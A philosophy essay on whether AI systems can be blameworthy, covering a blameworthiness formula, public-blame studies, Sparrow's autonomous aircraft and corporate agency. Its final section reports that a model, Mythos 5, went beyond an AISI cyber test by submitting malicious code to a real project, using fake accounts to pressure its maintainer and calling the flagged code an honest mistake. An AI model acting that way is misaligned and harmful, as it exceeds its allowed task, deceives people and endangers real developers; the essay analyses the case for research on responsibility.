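Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, propose a way to calculate how blameworthy an agent is for a harm. They compare what the agent did with each thing it could have done instead. Relative to one alternative, the degree of blameworthiness is

δ × (N − k)/N.

Here δ is how much the alternative would have lowered the probability of the harm, and k is how much more it would have cost the agent. If either would be negative, it is set to 0. N is greater than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less costs count as an excuse. The agent's overall degree is the highest value for any alternative.

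The discount for cost deals with cases like that of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Doing so would have lowered the chance of Tom's death from 1 to 0, but people don't usually blame someone for not sacrificing their life. If N is only slightly greater than the cost of dying, Bob's degree of blameworthiness is close to 0.

The following numbers for Tesber are invented.

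| Action | Chance that the man dies | Cost in lost fares |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0.9 | $0 |
| Turn back | 0.3 | $8 |
| Stop and call an ambulance | 0.1 | $20 |

Let N be 100. Compared with turning back, driving on has a degree of 0.6 × 92/100 = 0.552. Compared with stopping, it has a degree of 0.8 × 80/100 = 0.64. Tesber's overall degree is the larger of the two, 0.64. If N is 1,000, the lost fare hardly matters and the overall degree rises to 0.784. If N is 25, the comparison with stopping gives only 0.16, so the overall degree is the 0.408 from the comparison with turning back. The result therefore depends heavily on N, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of N is somewhat subjective. They also take costs from the agent's own preferences, so a taxi that valued fares more would have a lower degree unless whoever applies the formula chose a larger N to compensate.

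The result also depends on whose probabilities go into the formula. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who prescribes a fatal drug because he was too lazy to read the warnings. They would judge him by the probabilities he should have had. If Tesber's camera gave only a 2% chance that the shape in the road was a man, then δ is 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016, and with N at 100 the degree is about 0.013. Using the probability a good camera would have given restores the higher figure. But the doctor could have read the warnings, whereas Tesber could not have fitted itself with a better camera, so the higher figure seems to measure the manufacturer's fault.

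Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, discusses a case that is a problem for any measure based only on the chance of harm. Two snipers shoot a victim through the heart at the same moment. If each was certain that the other would fire, neither could have lowered the chance of death, so δ is 0 for both, yet both are clearly responsible. Beckers therefore thinks an agent should minimise the chance of the harm and, where possible, the chance of being a cause of it. Tesber would need the same correction if it knew that the taxi behind was certain to hit the man anyway.

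None of this shows that Tesber can be blameworthy. Suppose an automatic barrier at a level crossing stays up as a train approaches, and lowering it would have cut the chance of a death from 0.5 to 0 with no downside. If we count "stay up" and "go down" as its available actions, its degree of blameworthiness is 0.5, but nobody thinks the barrier is morally to blame. The formula measures how blameworthy an agent is, given that it can be blamed at all. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say they simply assume that agents have choices. Beckers likewise assumes that the control condition holds, and treats an AI system as controlling anything it does while its program runs correctly. That is a reasonable simplification for programmers, but it assumes part of what a defender of premise 6 has to prove.

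### Whether people blame machines

Researchers have also asked members of the public. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) analysed the answers of 513 Americans. Each participant read one version of a story in which Jarvis spreads a new fertiliser on potato fields. Jarvis was a human employee, a company, or a robot able to make its own decisions, and either knew or did not know that the fertiliser pollutes groundwater. In some versions a dry season led to serious illness, and in others heavy rain prevented any harm. Participants rated how much blame Jarvis deserved on a scale from 1 to 7.

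Jarvis's knowledge affected blame far more than the kind of agent Jarvis was, although people generally blamed the robot somewhat less than the human. Participants were as willing to say that the robot "knew" about the pollution as that it "had information" about it. Strangely, they blamed the robot that knew less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suspect that people look for a human who is responsible when real harm occurs.

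Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments with 50 to 160 British and American participants each. In the basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money and the AI decides to hack bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average blame ratings were 78 for the AI and 45 for the user. When the user had ordered the hacking, a new sample gave the AI 47 and the user 87. In another version, an AI told a human to make money and the human chose to hack. People blamed this human more than an AI that had made the same choice, with ratings of about 94 and 74. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) likewise reports that people shift responsibility towards the human member of a team.

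*The Double Standard of Ownership* notes that people generally blame artificial agents less than humans, but often blame self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents. Yet people don't seem to regard the car as more of a moral agent than a human driver. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, participants gave an AI driver an average moral agency rating of 3.06, compared with 3.52 for a human driver. The gap appeared only when the driver made a utilitarian decision, one aimed at the best overall result.

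A rating scale makes it easy to give a machine some blame, because people can do so without blaming anyone else less. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead had 199 Americans act as jurors and divide 100% of the fault among a victim, a user, the company that deployed an AI system, and the system itself. Each participant judged two of four cases, such as one in which an AI system deleted a business's data. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the system some fault in at least one.

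The researchers then told participants that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. One participant who had first given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the system 15% now gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the system, some of its share went to the victim or the user instead of the company. Rescaling the remaining shares to total 100% explains part of this, but in 26 of the 95 cases that Nguyen and colleagues could check, the victim or the user received more than rescaling would explain.

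Blaming the system was at most weakly correlated with believing that AI systems can plan or feel. The correlations were 0.12 and 0.11, and the true values could easily be zero. This evidence is indirect, because the questions about minds concerned the AI systems people use every day, not those in the stories. But it suggests that many people who blame a machine are not treating it as a conscious wrongdoer. Stuart and Kneer say that such findings cannot settle whether machines are proper targets of blame.

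### What blaming a taxi can achieve

*Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025), a paper on the public's desire to punish AI, quotes the objection that blame without a responsible subject is "merely shouting into the void". Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, argue that blame can be useful even if its target cannot understand it. People still condemn American slaveholders, who can no longer explain themselves or apologise. This helps the living understand what was wrong and make clear that they reject it. Similarly, pedestrians who condemn Tesber can stand up for their own safety and show solidarity with the man's family.

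Blame might also change how the taxi drives. Engineers could reprogram Tesber after complaints, or build a taxi that treats expressions of blame as feedback. Altehenger and Menges point out that such a taxi would not suffer from weakness of will or respond by blaming somebody else. But Stuart and Kneer warn that if people blame machines less when the harm is worse, a machine that learns from blame could end up choosing the more harmful option.

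Blame can also be a way of managing a relationship, an idea that Altehenger and Menges take from T. M. Scanlon. After a fatal ferry accident, a government may stop trusting the ferry company and revoke its licence. Passengers could similarly stop trusting Tesber. Altehenger and Menges think blaming a machine can serve every traditional purpose of blame except retribution, because being blamed does not hurt a machine. They also doubt that retribution is valuable.

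Altehenger and Menges conclude only that people have some reason to blame AI systems, which other reasons may outweigh. One reason against doing so is that blaming the taxi may distract people from a company that is really at fault. The results of Nguyen and colleagues make this worry more serious, since some of the fault people first assigned to a machine was later assigned to the victim. Altehenger and Menges reply that sometimes no human is to blame, and that sometimes the victim needs immediate support while the culprit is out of reach.

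Even when blaming Tesber is useful, Tesber may not deserve it. Condemning a taxi that sees only obstacles would protest against the killing, support the family and warn other passengers just as well as condemning one that predicts the man's death and his family's grief. But only the second taxi could have disregarded the man's life, so it is a better candidate for blame for some reason other than usefulness. Altehenger and Menges suggest that undeserved blame is not unfair to a machine it cannot harm. That may be a reason not to worry about the taxi's interests, but it would still be a mistake to call the first taxi ruthless.

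## An autonomous weapon that kills surrendering soldiers

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines a pilotless aircraft, controlled by an artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have put down their weapons and signalled that they want to surrender. Its sensors are working, its orders were clear, and it makes the decision "with full knowledge of the situation". It also has a reason. It might have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or it might want revenge for robots that the enemy recently destroyed. This would plainly be a war crime if a human pilot had done it, and Sparrow asks whom we should try when an artificial intelligence did it.

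It was never clear whether Tesber, the taxi, understood that the man in the lane mattered. The aircraft knows much more about what it is doing, so there is a stronger case for holding it accountable to the soldiers' families. But if the aircraft has no phenomenal consciousness, nothing anyone does to it will hurt it, and many philosophers think this is enough to exempt it from accountability.

### Three possible defendants

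The programmers might be to blame if they were careless. But they may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and it may since have learned from experience in ways nobody could predict. Sparrow thinks blaming them would then be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commanding officer is a more natural choice, since an officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible for shells that go astray. But a shell doesn't choose where it lands, and the more the aircraft decides for itself, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible for its decisions.

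That leaves the aircraft, and Sparrow argues that it can't be responsible either.

1. To be morally responsible is to be an appropriate target of blame or praise, and so of punishment or reward.
2. Nothing is an appropriate target of punishment unless we can at least conceive of punishing it.
3. Treatment counts as punishment only if its target suffers, and suffers in a way that would make us feel we had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent.
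4. For the foreseeable future, machines will not be able to suffer like this.

Machines will therefore not be morally responsible for the foreseeable future. Stopping the aircraft's wages, locking it in a hangar or scrapping it might satisfy an army's desire for revenge, but would not be punishment. If engineers built an aircraft that could suffer in the right way, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines to war.

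Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers. A commander does not control what an armed child decides to do, and the child is not responsible for it, so nobody is responsible for the deaths that result. Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that deploying weapons like the aircraft would be wrong.

In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in The Gradient, the philosopher Zac Cogley describes a reply by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. If engineers properly design a bridge to survive the worst storm in 500 years and a worse one destroys it, there may be no one to blame. Simpson and Müller think it is likewise acceptable for armies to use robots that endanger non-combatants less than human soldiers would, provided the risk is as low as technology allows. Cogley objects that an army could say the same about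 a well-trained battalion. Its low rate of war crimes might justify sending it into battle, but would not settle whether a soldier who shot prisoners was to blame. This seems right, so the question about the aircraft remains even if deploying it was justified.

The comparison with child soldiers also exposes a weakness in Sparrow's argument. Children can suffer, but he exempts them from responsibility because they don't understand the full moral significance of what they do. If an agent did understand this, it is not obvious why it would also need to be able to suffer in order to be responsible. Sparrow also moves quickly from blame to punishment in step 1, although one can think Babila cruel without thinking that she deserves to be punished. His argument would be stronger if an agent that could not feel also could not understand the moral significance of its actions.

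### Knowing what pain is like

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that an autonomous weapon could not be morally responsible for killing surrendering soldiers. Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one, but has no experiences. A moral zombie gives to charity, breaks promises and insults people, but feels no pleasure, remorse or sympathy. Véliz thinks that calling such a creature a moral agent is incoherent, and that algorithms resemble it in the respects that matter.

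Suppose a moral zombie is standing on your foot, you ask it to move because it is hurting you, and it steps off. Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason you gave, because it has never felt pain and so doesn't know what is bad about pain. She doesn't require an agent to have felt every kind of pain, since people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, but it must have felt something good or bad. She also argues, following David Hume, that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act morally. For a machine that feels nothing, values are only "items on a list", perhaps with a number attached to each.

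She also says that algorithms cannot question the goals their makers gave them, so a killer robot could never become a pacifist. That may have been true of the systems she had in mind, but some moral zombies would desert the army and join peace marches, because they behave as people do. The objection to zombies must therefore rest only on their lack of feeling.

Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, gives a different reason. He thinks a moral agent must choose freely and know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong involves having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, noticing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. He admits that none of these conditions refers to consciousness, but thinks they presuppose it. He says it is rational to praise or censure only beings that can feel things such as pride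 and shame. Torrance, in *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents*, considers a related position, the "Organic view", on which computers are unlikely to be sentient and so cannot be full moral agents.

Himma's point about shame concerns the response to wrongdoing. Even if it makes no sense to censure something that can't feel ashamed, it might still have known that it was doing wrong. So Véliz's arguments, not Himma's, bear on whether the aircraft understood what it did.

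### Semler's unfeeling agent

Semler imagines a team that can give a robot any capacity except consciousness, and asks which of four parts of moral agency the robot would have to lack.

She begins with intentional action, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone can believe for years that Switzerland is a country without the belief feeling like anything. They can also want a marker for writing on a whiteboard without feeling anything. If getting what we want causes pleasure, the desire and the pleasure seem to be different things, which counts against theories that define desire by pleasure.

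The robot also needs moral concepts. Raffaele Rodogno argues that an agent can't fully grasp the concept of wrongness without moral emotions, just as a blind woman who identifies colours with a device can't fully grasp red. She can't know from experience why some colours are calming. Semler replies that the woman still has the concept of red, and can learn which colours calm people and why. Semler thinks pain is similar. We know our own pain by feeling it, but we think about other people's pain without feeling theirs, and most of our obligations concern other people's pain.

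On Semler's account, an agent that is responsive to moral reasons must notice morally relevant facts, treat them as reasons, and be able to change what it does because of them. The aircraft could notice a white flag, count it as a reason against attacking, and turn away. Véliz would say that the aircraft has not responded to a reason unless it feels the reason's pull. Semler answers that people often feel such a pull but sometimes do the right thing while feeling nothing, or while their feelings pull the other way. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has suggested that unmanned weapons might behave better than soldiers because they would not be frightened or frustrated.

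The last capacity is moral understanding. Semler borrows Alison Hills's account, on which someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusion about similar cases. Engineers could test the aircraft for this. If it knows only that it must not fire on white flags, it may shoot an enemy pilot who has bailed out of a burning plane, whereas if it understands why surrender protects people, it should see that the pilot is out of the fight too.

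Nothing in this test requires feeling, but Véliz can object that the test omits what matters. Semler replies that moral understanding always extends beyond our own experience. Mel doesn't know what depression is like just from having been sad, and nobody knows what it is like for an octopus to suffer, yet people can understand why both matter. These examples don't settle the matter, because everyone in them has felt something. Semler concedes that nothing we know of has moral understanding without any consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative. She thinks her opponents must now explain why a little experience of pain would make so much difference.

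Perhaps a machine that feels nothing can still be morally responsible. A colour-blind driver who knows that the top light means stop has no excuse for driving through it, even though he has never seen red. But the top light means stop only by convention, whereas pain seems to be bad because of how it feels. An agent that has never felt anything might know that pain is bad only from what others say, as someone deaf from birth knows that a symphony is beautiful.

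Even so, the epistemic condition requires only awareness of an act's moral character, and people can become aware of something by being told about it or working it out. The aircraft's crime also doesn't depend much on pain, since the soldiers may have died instantly. Killing them was so clearly wrong because they had made themselves defenceless, trusting the other side to spare them. An agent could grasp that it was betraying this trust without knowing what a burn feels like. Véliz might reply that such an agent could not see why the soldiers' lives were worth sparing, and that is harder to answer. Still, her view is more plausible for torture than for this case.

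The aircraft must also be aware that it is itself doing the bombing. Semler requires a moral agent to have access consciousness. If access consciousness is enough for first-person thought, which is disputed, the aircraft can meet this awareness condition.

### Guilt that does not hurt

Cogley proposes building military robots that can be blamed because they respond to blame. In his version of the aircraft's story, it had learned that enemy soldiers had recently faked a surrender and then attacked the troops who accepted it, so it bombed the column on purpose. Afterwards its own side tells it that it did wrong. It then enters a state he calls "machine guilt", which represents that it acted wrongly and how serious the wrong was, and makes it revise its assessment of similar acts. This state has the same function as human guilt but isn't unpleasant.

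Cogley thinks robots that work among people will need something like this, because no fixed set of rules can cover everything people do, and criticism is one way people learn what the rules leave out. Engineers might begin by training a network on battlefield recordings and simulations in which people had scored the possible actions on moral grounds. He admits that such robots are a long way off.

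Every program that learns from its mistakes has an internal signal that makes it revise itself. A spam filter has one, but nobody thinks it has guilt, or even a painless equivalent, when a user moves an email out of the junk folder. If machine guilt is more than error correction, it must be because the robot represents its act as *wrong*, and not merely as something that lowers its score. Machine guilt therefore presupposes the moral understanding that Véliz and Semler disagree about, so it cannot provide that understanding.

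If the aircraft does have that understanding, Cogley thinks it deserves blame. He thinks an agent deserves blame when the functions of blame suit it. One function is to mark an act as wrong, and the aircraft's act was wrong. Another is to get the wrongdoer to acknowledge this, which the aircraft can do. He accepts that punishment must harm its target, so he uses "punishment*" for disabling or destroying a robot in a way that expresses condemnation. Punishing people can deter others, restore trust and teach the offender, and he argues that punishment* can do the same. If people still want the robot to be hurt after punishment* has achieved all this, he thinks they are just being sadistic.

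Retributivists, who think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, will say he assumes they are mistaken. He also admits that engineers could build the robot so that telling it that it had done wrong would be enough to trigger machine guilt. Punishing* it would then teach it nothing that a message could not, and the only remaining reason to do so would be the effect on everyone else. Véliz calls punishing robots "mere staging", and she would be largely right about a robot like this.

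Two other authors reach similar conclusions by defining responsibility less strictly. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, argues that praise and blame can only respond to behaviour, since nobody can see another person's reasons directly. A robot that reliably follows moral rules would therefore be as responsible as our practices require. But behaviour can be evidence of responsibility without being the same thing, just as symptoms are evidence of a disease. Søvik (2022), in *How a non-conscious robot could be an agent*, holds that human consciousness is not physical, but still thinks that unconscious robots could have a capacity for responsibility, which he defines as the ability to deliberate and change for the better because others hold them responsible. This theory gives people a reason to hold the aircraft responsible, but does not address what the aircraft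 deserves.

### Whether anyone can deserve an unfelt sanction

If a court strips a dead general of his medals for ordering a massacre, many people would say he deserves it, even though he will never know. So a sanction can apparently be deserved without being felt. But the general once cared about his reputation, and some philosophers think people can be harmed after death because their wishes can still go unfulfilled. On such a theory, frustrating an agent's desires harms the agent, whether or not it feels anything bad, so grounding an aircraft that wants to fly would harm the aircraft.

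Sparrow considers punishing a machine by frustrating its desires, but decides that this would not be enough because a grieving relative could not take it seriously. He may be right that the families would not feel justice had been done if they were told the aircraft could no longer play chess. But this shows only that frustrating its desires is a poor substitute for making it suffer. The families might still think it right to ground the aircraft permanently, and not only because it is dangerous.

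A sanction also differs from the condemnation it expresses. The general deserves public condemnation for doing something terrible, and people would be equally justified in condemning the aircraft if it knew what it was doing, even if it had no interests. But the aircraft cannot deserve a sanction whose whole purpose is to make it suffer.

### Psychopaths

Some people also lack much of the feeling that normally accompanies moral judgement. Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose main signs include callousness, a lack of remorse, and impulsive or antisocial behaviour. Véliz uses it to show that intelligence does not guarantee moral agency. She says that psychopaths can discuss moral arguments and report what other people think is right, but have no moral convictions of their own.

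Psychologists have tested this by asking people about two kinds of rule. Most people, including young children, think that hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class is wrong only because a rule forbids it. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair put such questions to ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British high-security hospitals. The psychopaths did not draw the distinction. Surprisingly, they said that breaking either kind of rule would be wrong even with permission. Blair suggested that they were trying to show how well they had learned the rules, in the hope of release. They were also less likely to mention the victim when they explained why an act was wrong.

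That study was very small, and a larger one did not confirm its main result. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tested 109 prison inmates. To remove the incentive to call every act wrong, they told the inmates how many of the listed acts other people considered wrong even without a rule, and asked them to identify those acts. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the inmates did, although some components did. A 2018 meta-analysis by Julia Marshall and colleagues found that psychopathy was only weakly related to moral judgement in general.

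It now seems unlikely that psychopaths simply can't tell moral rules from conventional ones. But someone who knew only what other people think could pass the 2012 test, and Véliz agrees that psychopaths have that knowledge. The research therefore somewhat supports Semler's claim that an agent can use moral concepts without much moral feeling, but it doesn't show whether such an agent sees moral considerations as reasons.

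Philosophers disagree about whether psychopaths are to blame for what they do. Neil Levy argues that they are not fully responsible, because they cannot appreciate moral reasons as moral reasons and did not choose to be that way. Michael McKenna also exempts them. Matthew Talbert replies that a psychopath who knows that you object to being hurt, and decides that your objection doesn't count, treats you with contempt whether or not he could have seen things differently. Gary Watson and David Shoemaker take the intermediate view that a psychopath's acts can show that he is cruel, but that it is inappropriate to make moral demands of someone who can't recognise their force. Semler suggests that psychopaths may "just be bad moral agents", or that poor self-government may impair them more than a lack of empathy does.

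The intermediate position seems the most plausible for a psychopath who can't see another person's pain as a reason, though it is not clear how many psychopaths are like that. It would also apply to an aircraft with the same limitation, but an aircraft need not have it. Psychopaths usually want things for themselves and care little about anyone else. Engineers could give even an aircraft without feelings an intrinsic desire that other people live. It would then have a concern for others that many psychopaths lack.

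Véliz points out that psychopaths have experiences, so they can't show whether an agent could have no experiences at all. She adds that more callous psychopaths tend to tolerate more pain, which she takes as a hint that their trouble with morality may begin with a weaker sense of their own pain.

### A ferry company

Corporations are a better test in one respect, because a company probably has no experiences. In *What is it like to be a group agent?* (2016), List tentatively argues that groups are not conscious, using a theory that links consciousness to how a system integrates information. Yet people blame companies. In 1987, the passenger ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company's safety procedures were terrible, but no individual bore as much legal responsibility as the disaster seemed to call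 for.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that the company itself was a candidate for responsibility. To be fit to be held responsible, an entity must be able to make moral judgements about its choices and act on them, have the information those judgements require, and control what it chooses. A well-organised company can do this through its board, ethics committee and compliance department. Companies are also artificial systems, since people deliberately organise them, and List thinks of them as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of chips.

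List and Philip Pettit have shown that a company's judgements need not be just those of its members. Suppose a ferry company allows a ship to sail if its doors are shut, its crew is rested and the weather is suitable. Three directors decide each point by majority vote. The following votes are invented.

| | Doors shut? | Crew rested? | Weather fit? | Safe to sail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | No | No |
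| Second director | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The company concludes that the ship is safe to sail, although every director thinks it isn't. If it sinks, each director can honestly say that they did not judge it safe. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) therefore holds that a group's responsibility does not reduce to that of its members.

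If a company can be accountable, Sparrow must be wrong to think that only an agent that can suffer can be responsible. Courts can fine a company or revoke its licence without causing it pain. He could reply that a fine hurts shareholders and employees, and that people who blame a company really want someone inside it to feel ashamed. That is probably true of some of the anger at the ferry company. But many people would want a company to admit its fault and pay compensation even if everyone who worked there at the time had since retired.

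The analogy with machines is weaker for moral understanding, because people make up a company but only build and operate an aircraft. If someone writes to a ferry company about a drowned brother, the person who reads the letter knows what grief is. The company may respond to moral reasons only because its members do. List acknowledges this worry, but answers that it matters whether the company responds, not how. He thinks machines might respond to moral reasons in a different way, but does not claim that any can yet. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argued in 2017 that some companies have states that work like guilt and indignation, even if the company as a whole feels nothing. These states resemble Cogley's machine guilt, but they too depend on people who can feel.

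We would have to remove the members' feelings to find out whether they matter. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* predicts that companies like Boeing will use AI systems as engineers, managers and inspectors, and warns against assuming that we can blame such mixed groups just as we blame human ones. If the ferry company replaced its staff one at a time with programs that feel nothing, eventually a program would read your letter, admit the company's fault and change the rule about the doors. The company's judgements and control would be the same as before, but nobody in it would mind that your brother drowned. Anyone who thinks the company would no longer be accountable must explain what the last human employee contributed. Véliz would say it was understanding, which brings back the disagreement with Semler, and the example of companies cannot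 settle it.

List also suggests that regulators should allow autonomous machines, such as the aircraft, to make high-stakes decisions only if the machines are fit to be held responsible or someone has agreed in advance to accept liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring machines to be moral is too demanding and that their quality can be checked in other ways. Accepting liability might partly answer Sparrow's worry about treating an officer unfairly, since an army can agree to compensate the families without anyone pretending that the officer chose the target. But compensating the families is different from blaming someone for the deaths, and it leaves open what the families may fittingly feel about the aircraft.

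### What the families could hold against it

If the aircraft understood that the soldiers had surrendered and that killing them was wrong, the families could rightly call it ruthless. The bombing would show that it cared more about saving money, or about revenge, than about the soldiers' lives, which is enough for attributability. It would not have to feel any of this, according to the theories of desire that cover Tesber's indifference. The aircraft could also be answerable. Sparrow says that relatives are entitled to know why someone died, and an aircraft that had reasons could explain them if the families asked.

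The aircraft could be held accountable only in part. It could recognise a demand for amends as justified, and help to meet it if it had wages or other property. It could also accept that it should never fly again. It is less clear whether it could satisfy the families' resentment. If it truthfully told them that it had done wrong and had changed, many would still feel that something was missing, because they wanted it to be sorry, and being sorry hurts. The aircraft can't satisfy resentment if that requires painful remorse, but it can if acknowledgement and change are enough. Semler accepts that her argument will not persuade philosophers who put emotions at the centre of responsibility, and their case is strongest on resentment.

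A similar distinction applies to basic desert. The aircraft could deserve condemnation just for having knowingly done wrong, but it could not deserve to suffer, because it has no experiences and so cannot suffer. A retributivist might reply that it could still deserve to suffer, just as a bankrupt person still owes money he cannot pay. But a bankrupt person could later get money, whereas the aircraft would have to become a different kind of thing before it could suffer.

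## A language model that attacked a software project during a test

Unlike Tesber and Sparrow's imaginary aircraft, Claude Mythos 5 is a real language model from the company Anthropic. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, was measuring how well the model could break into computers. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project that had no part in the test, and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. A person who did this would probably be committing a crime. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm.

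AISI later reran the episode many times, changing what the model had been able to learn about its target. Researchers can come close to sending a program back to the same moment in this way, but nobody can do that with Babila to see whether she would have spared her own daughter's foot.

### The test

The task was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and that the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general release models were off. Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs.

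The task was also faulty. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route, so the challenge was very hard or impossible to solve within the rules. In the worst run, the model tried permitted methods first. When they failed, it detected that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, a website where developers share code, and searched for a project that the machine might download.

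An outside developer examined the submission and warned that it was malicious. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model called the problem an honest mistake, pretended to fix it, and tried to add the malicious code again. It kept going until it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

Words like "tried" and "noticed" here describe the model's actions and the text it produced, including its chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. One question in this case is whether these words also apply in their full sense to anything in the model.

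Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it believed they were, it may have an excuse, since the epistemic condition requires awareness of what one is doing to others. Claude had a good excuse of this kind in separate incidents that Anthropic assessed in September. It had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected it to the real internet. Nobody had told Mythos 5 that GitHub was simulated, but AISI was still not sure in August when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

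### Changing what the model knew

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's replays. A long task produces more text than a model can handle at once, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, removed words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test.

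They then either let the model resume the task, with another program simulating the outside world's responses so that nobody could get hurt, or asked it direct questions about the maintainer. They ran the task 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, from no clarifications to 16.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But the clarifications did not reduce how often it attacked, and with all 16 in place it prepared or attempted an attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it prepared or attempted one in 3 of 25 runs.

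A second experiment put eight models through 100 invented scenarios of the same general kind.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
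| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but mostly because it predicted that it would fail, so this is poor evidence of a conscience. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because, in 89% of its runs, its output correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

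### Receptivity

A model that says an attack would harm a real person seems to recognise a reason against attacking. But in Fischer and Ravizza's theory, control is a property of the mechanism that actually produced the act, such as deliberation or habit. A sleepwalker who breaks a vase may have excellent judgement when awake, but was not using it when the vase broke.

Mythos 5 may be similar. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's alignment training, meant to make models act as intended, may carry over less well to long and difficult tasks than to direct questions. If so, the attack may have come from a process that did not recognise the maintainer's interests, unlike the process that produces the model's answers.

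The text that models wrote during the replays is better evidence, because it came from the process that was carrying out the attack. In one replay, Mythos 5 considered a move that would affect a discussion among real users and wrote "it's public GitHub, careful". It then decided that the scene was "presumably staged". In its system card, a report on its own tests of the model, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 sometimes acts recklessly in pursuit of a user's goal, and that analyses of the model's internal workings indicate awareness that such actions are transgressive while it is performing them. That finding comes from other tests, so it is better evidence of receptivity in general than of receptivity in the July run.

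Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs that ended in an attack included explicit written reasoning about real harm. In the other runs, the model may still have been aware of a maintainer, as a driver can be aware of other cars without thinking about them, but nobody has shown that it was.

### Reactivity

Fischer and Ravizza defend their low standard for reactivity by arguing that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason to do otherwise can react to any. A man who would skip a party to avoid losing his job is able to skip parties. If he goes to the party when his sick mother needs him, he could have stayed with her and chose not to.

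Alfred Mele objected with the story of Fred, whose severe fear of leaving home has kept him indoors for ten years. Fred misses his daughter's wedding next door, although he longs to be there. Because he would run out if the house caught fire, Fischer and Ravizza's standard implies that he is able to react to the wedding too, which seems wrong. They can reply that an extreme reason sometimes gives a person extra energy or focus, so that a different mechanism takes over. This reply protects their claim but makes it harder to apply, because someone has to determine when a strong reason changes the mechanism and when the same mechanism is responding to it.

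The same difficulty arises with Mythos 5. The "DO NOT ATTACK" section stopped it in 22 of 25 runs, so it can react to at least one reason to stop. If an agent that can react to one such reason can react to any, Mythos 5 could also have reacted to the 16 clarifications, and it meets Fischer and Ravizza's standard. But an explicit prohibition may affect Mythos 5 as the fire affects Fred, because training can attach a strong response to one kind of sentence and leave the response to another kind unchanged. Obeying the prohibition therefore doesn't show that Mythos 5 could have stopped in response to the clarifications or out of consideration for others.

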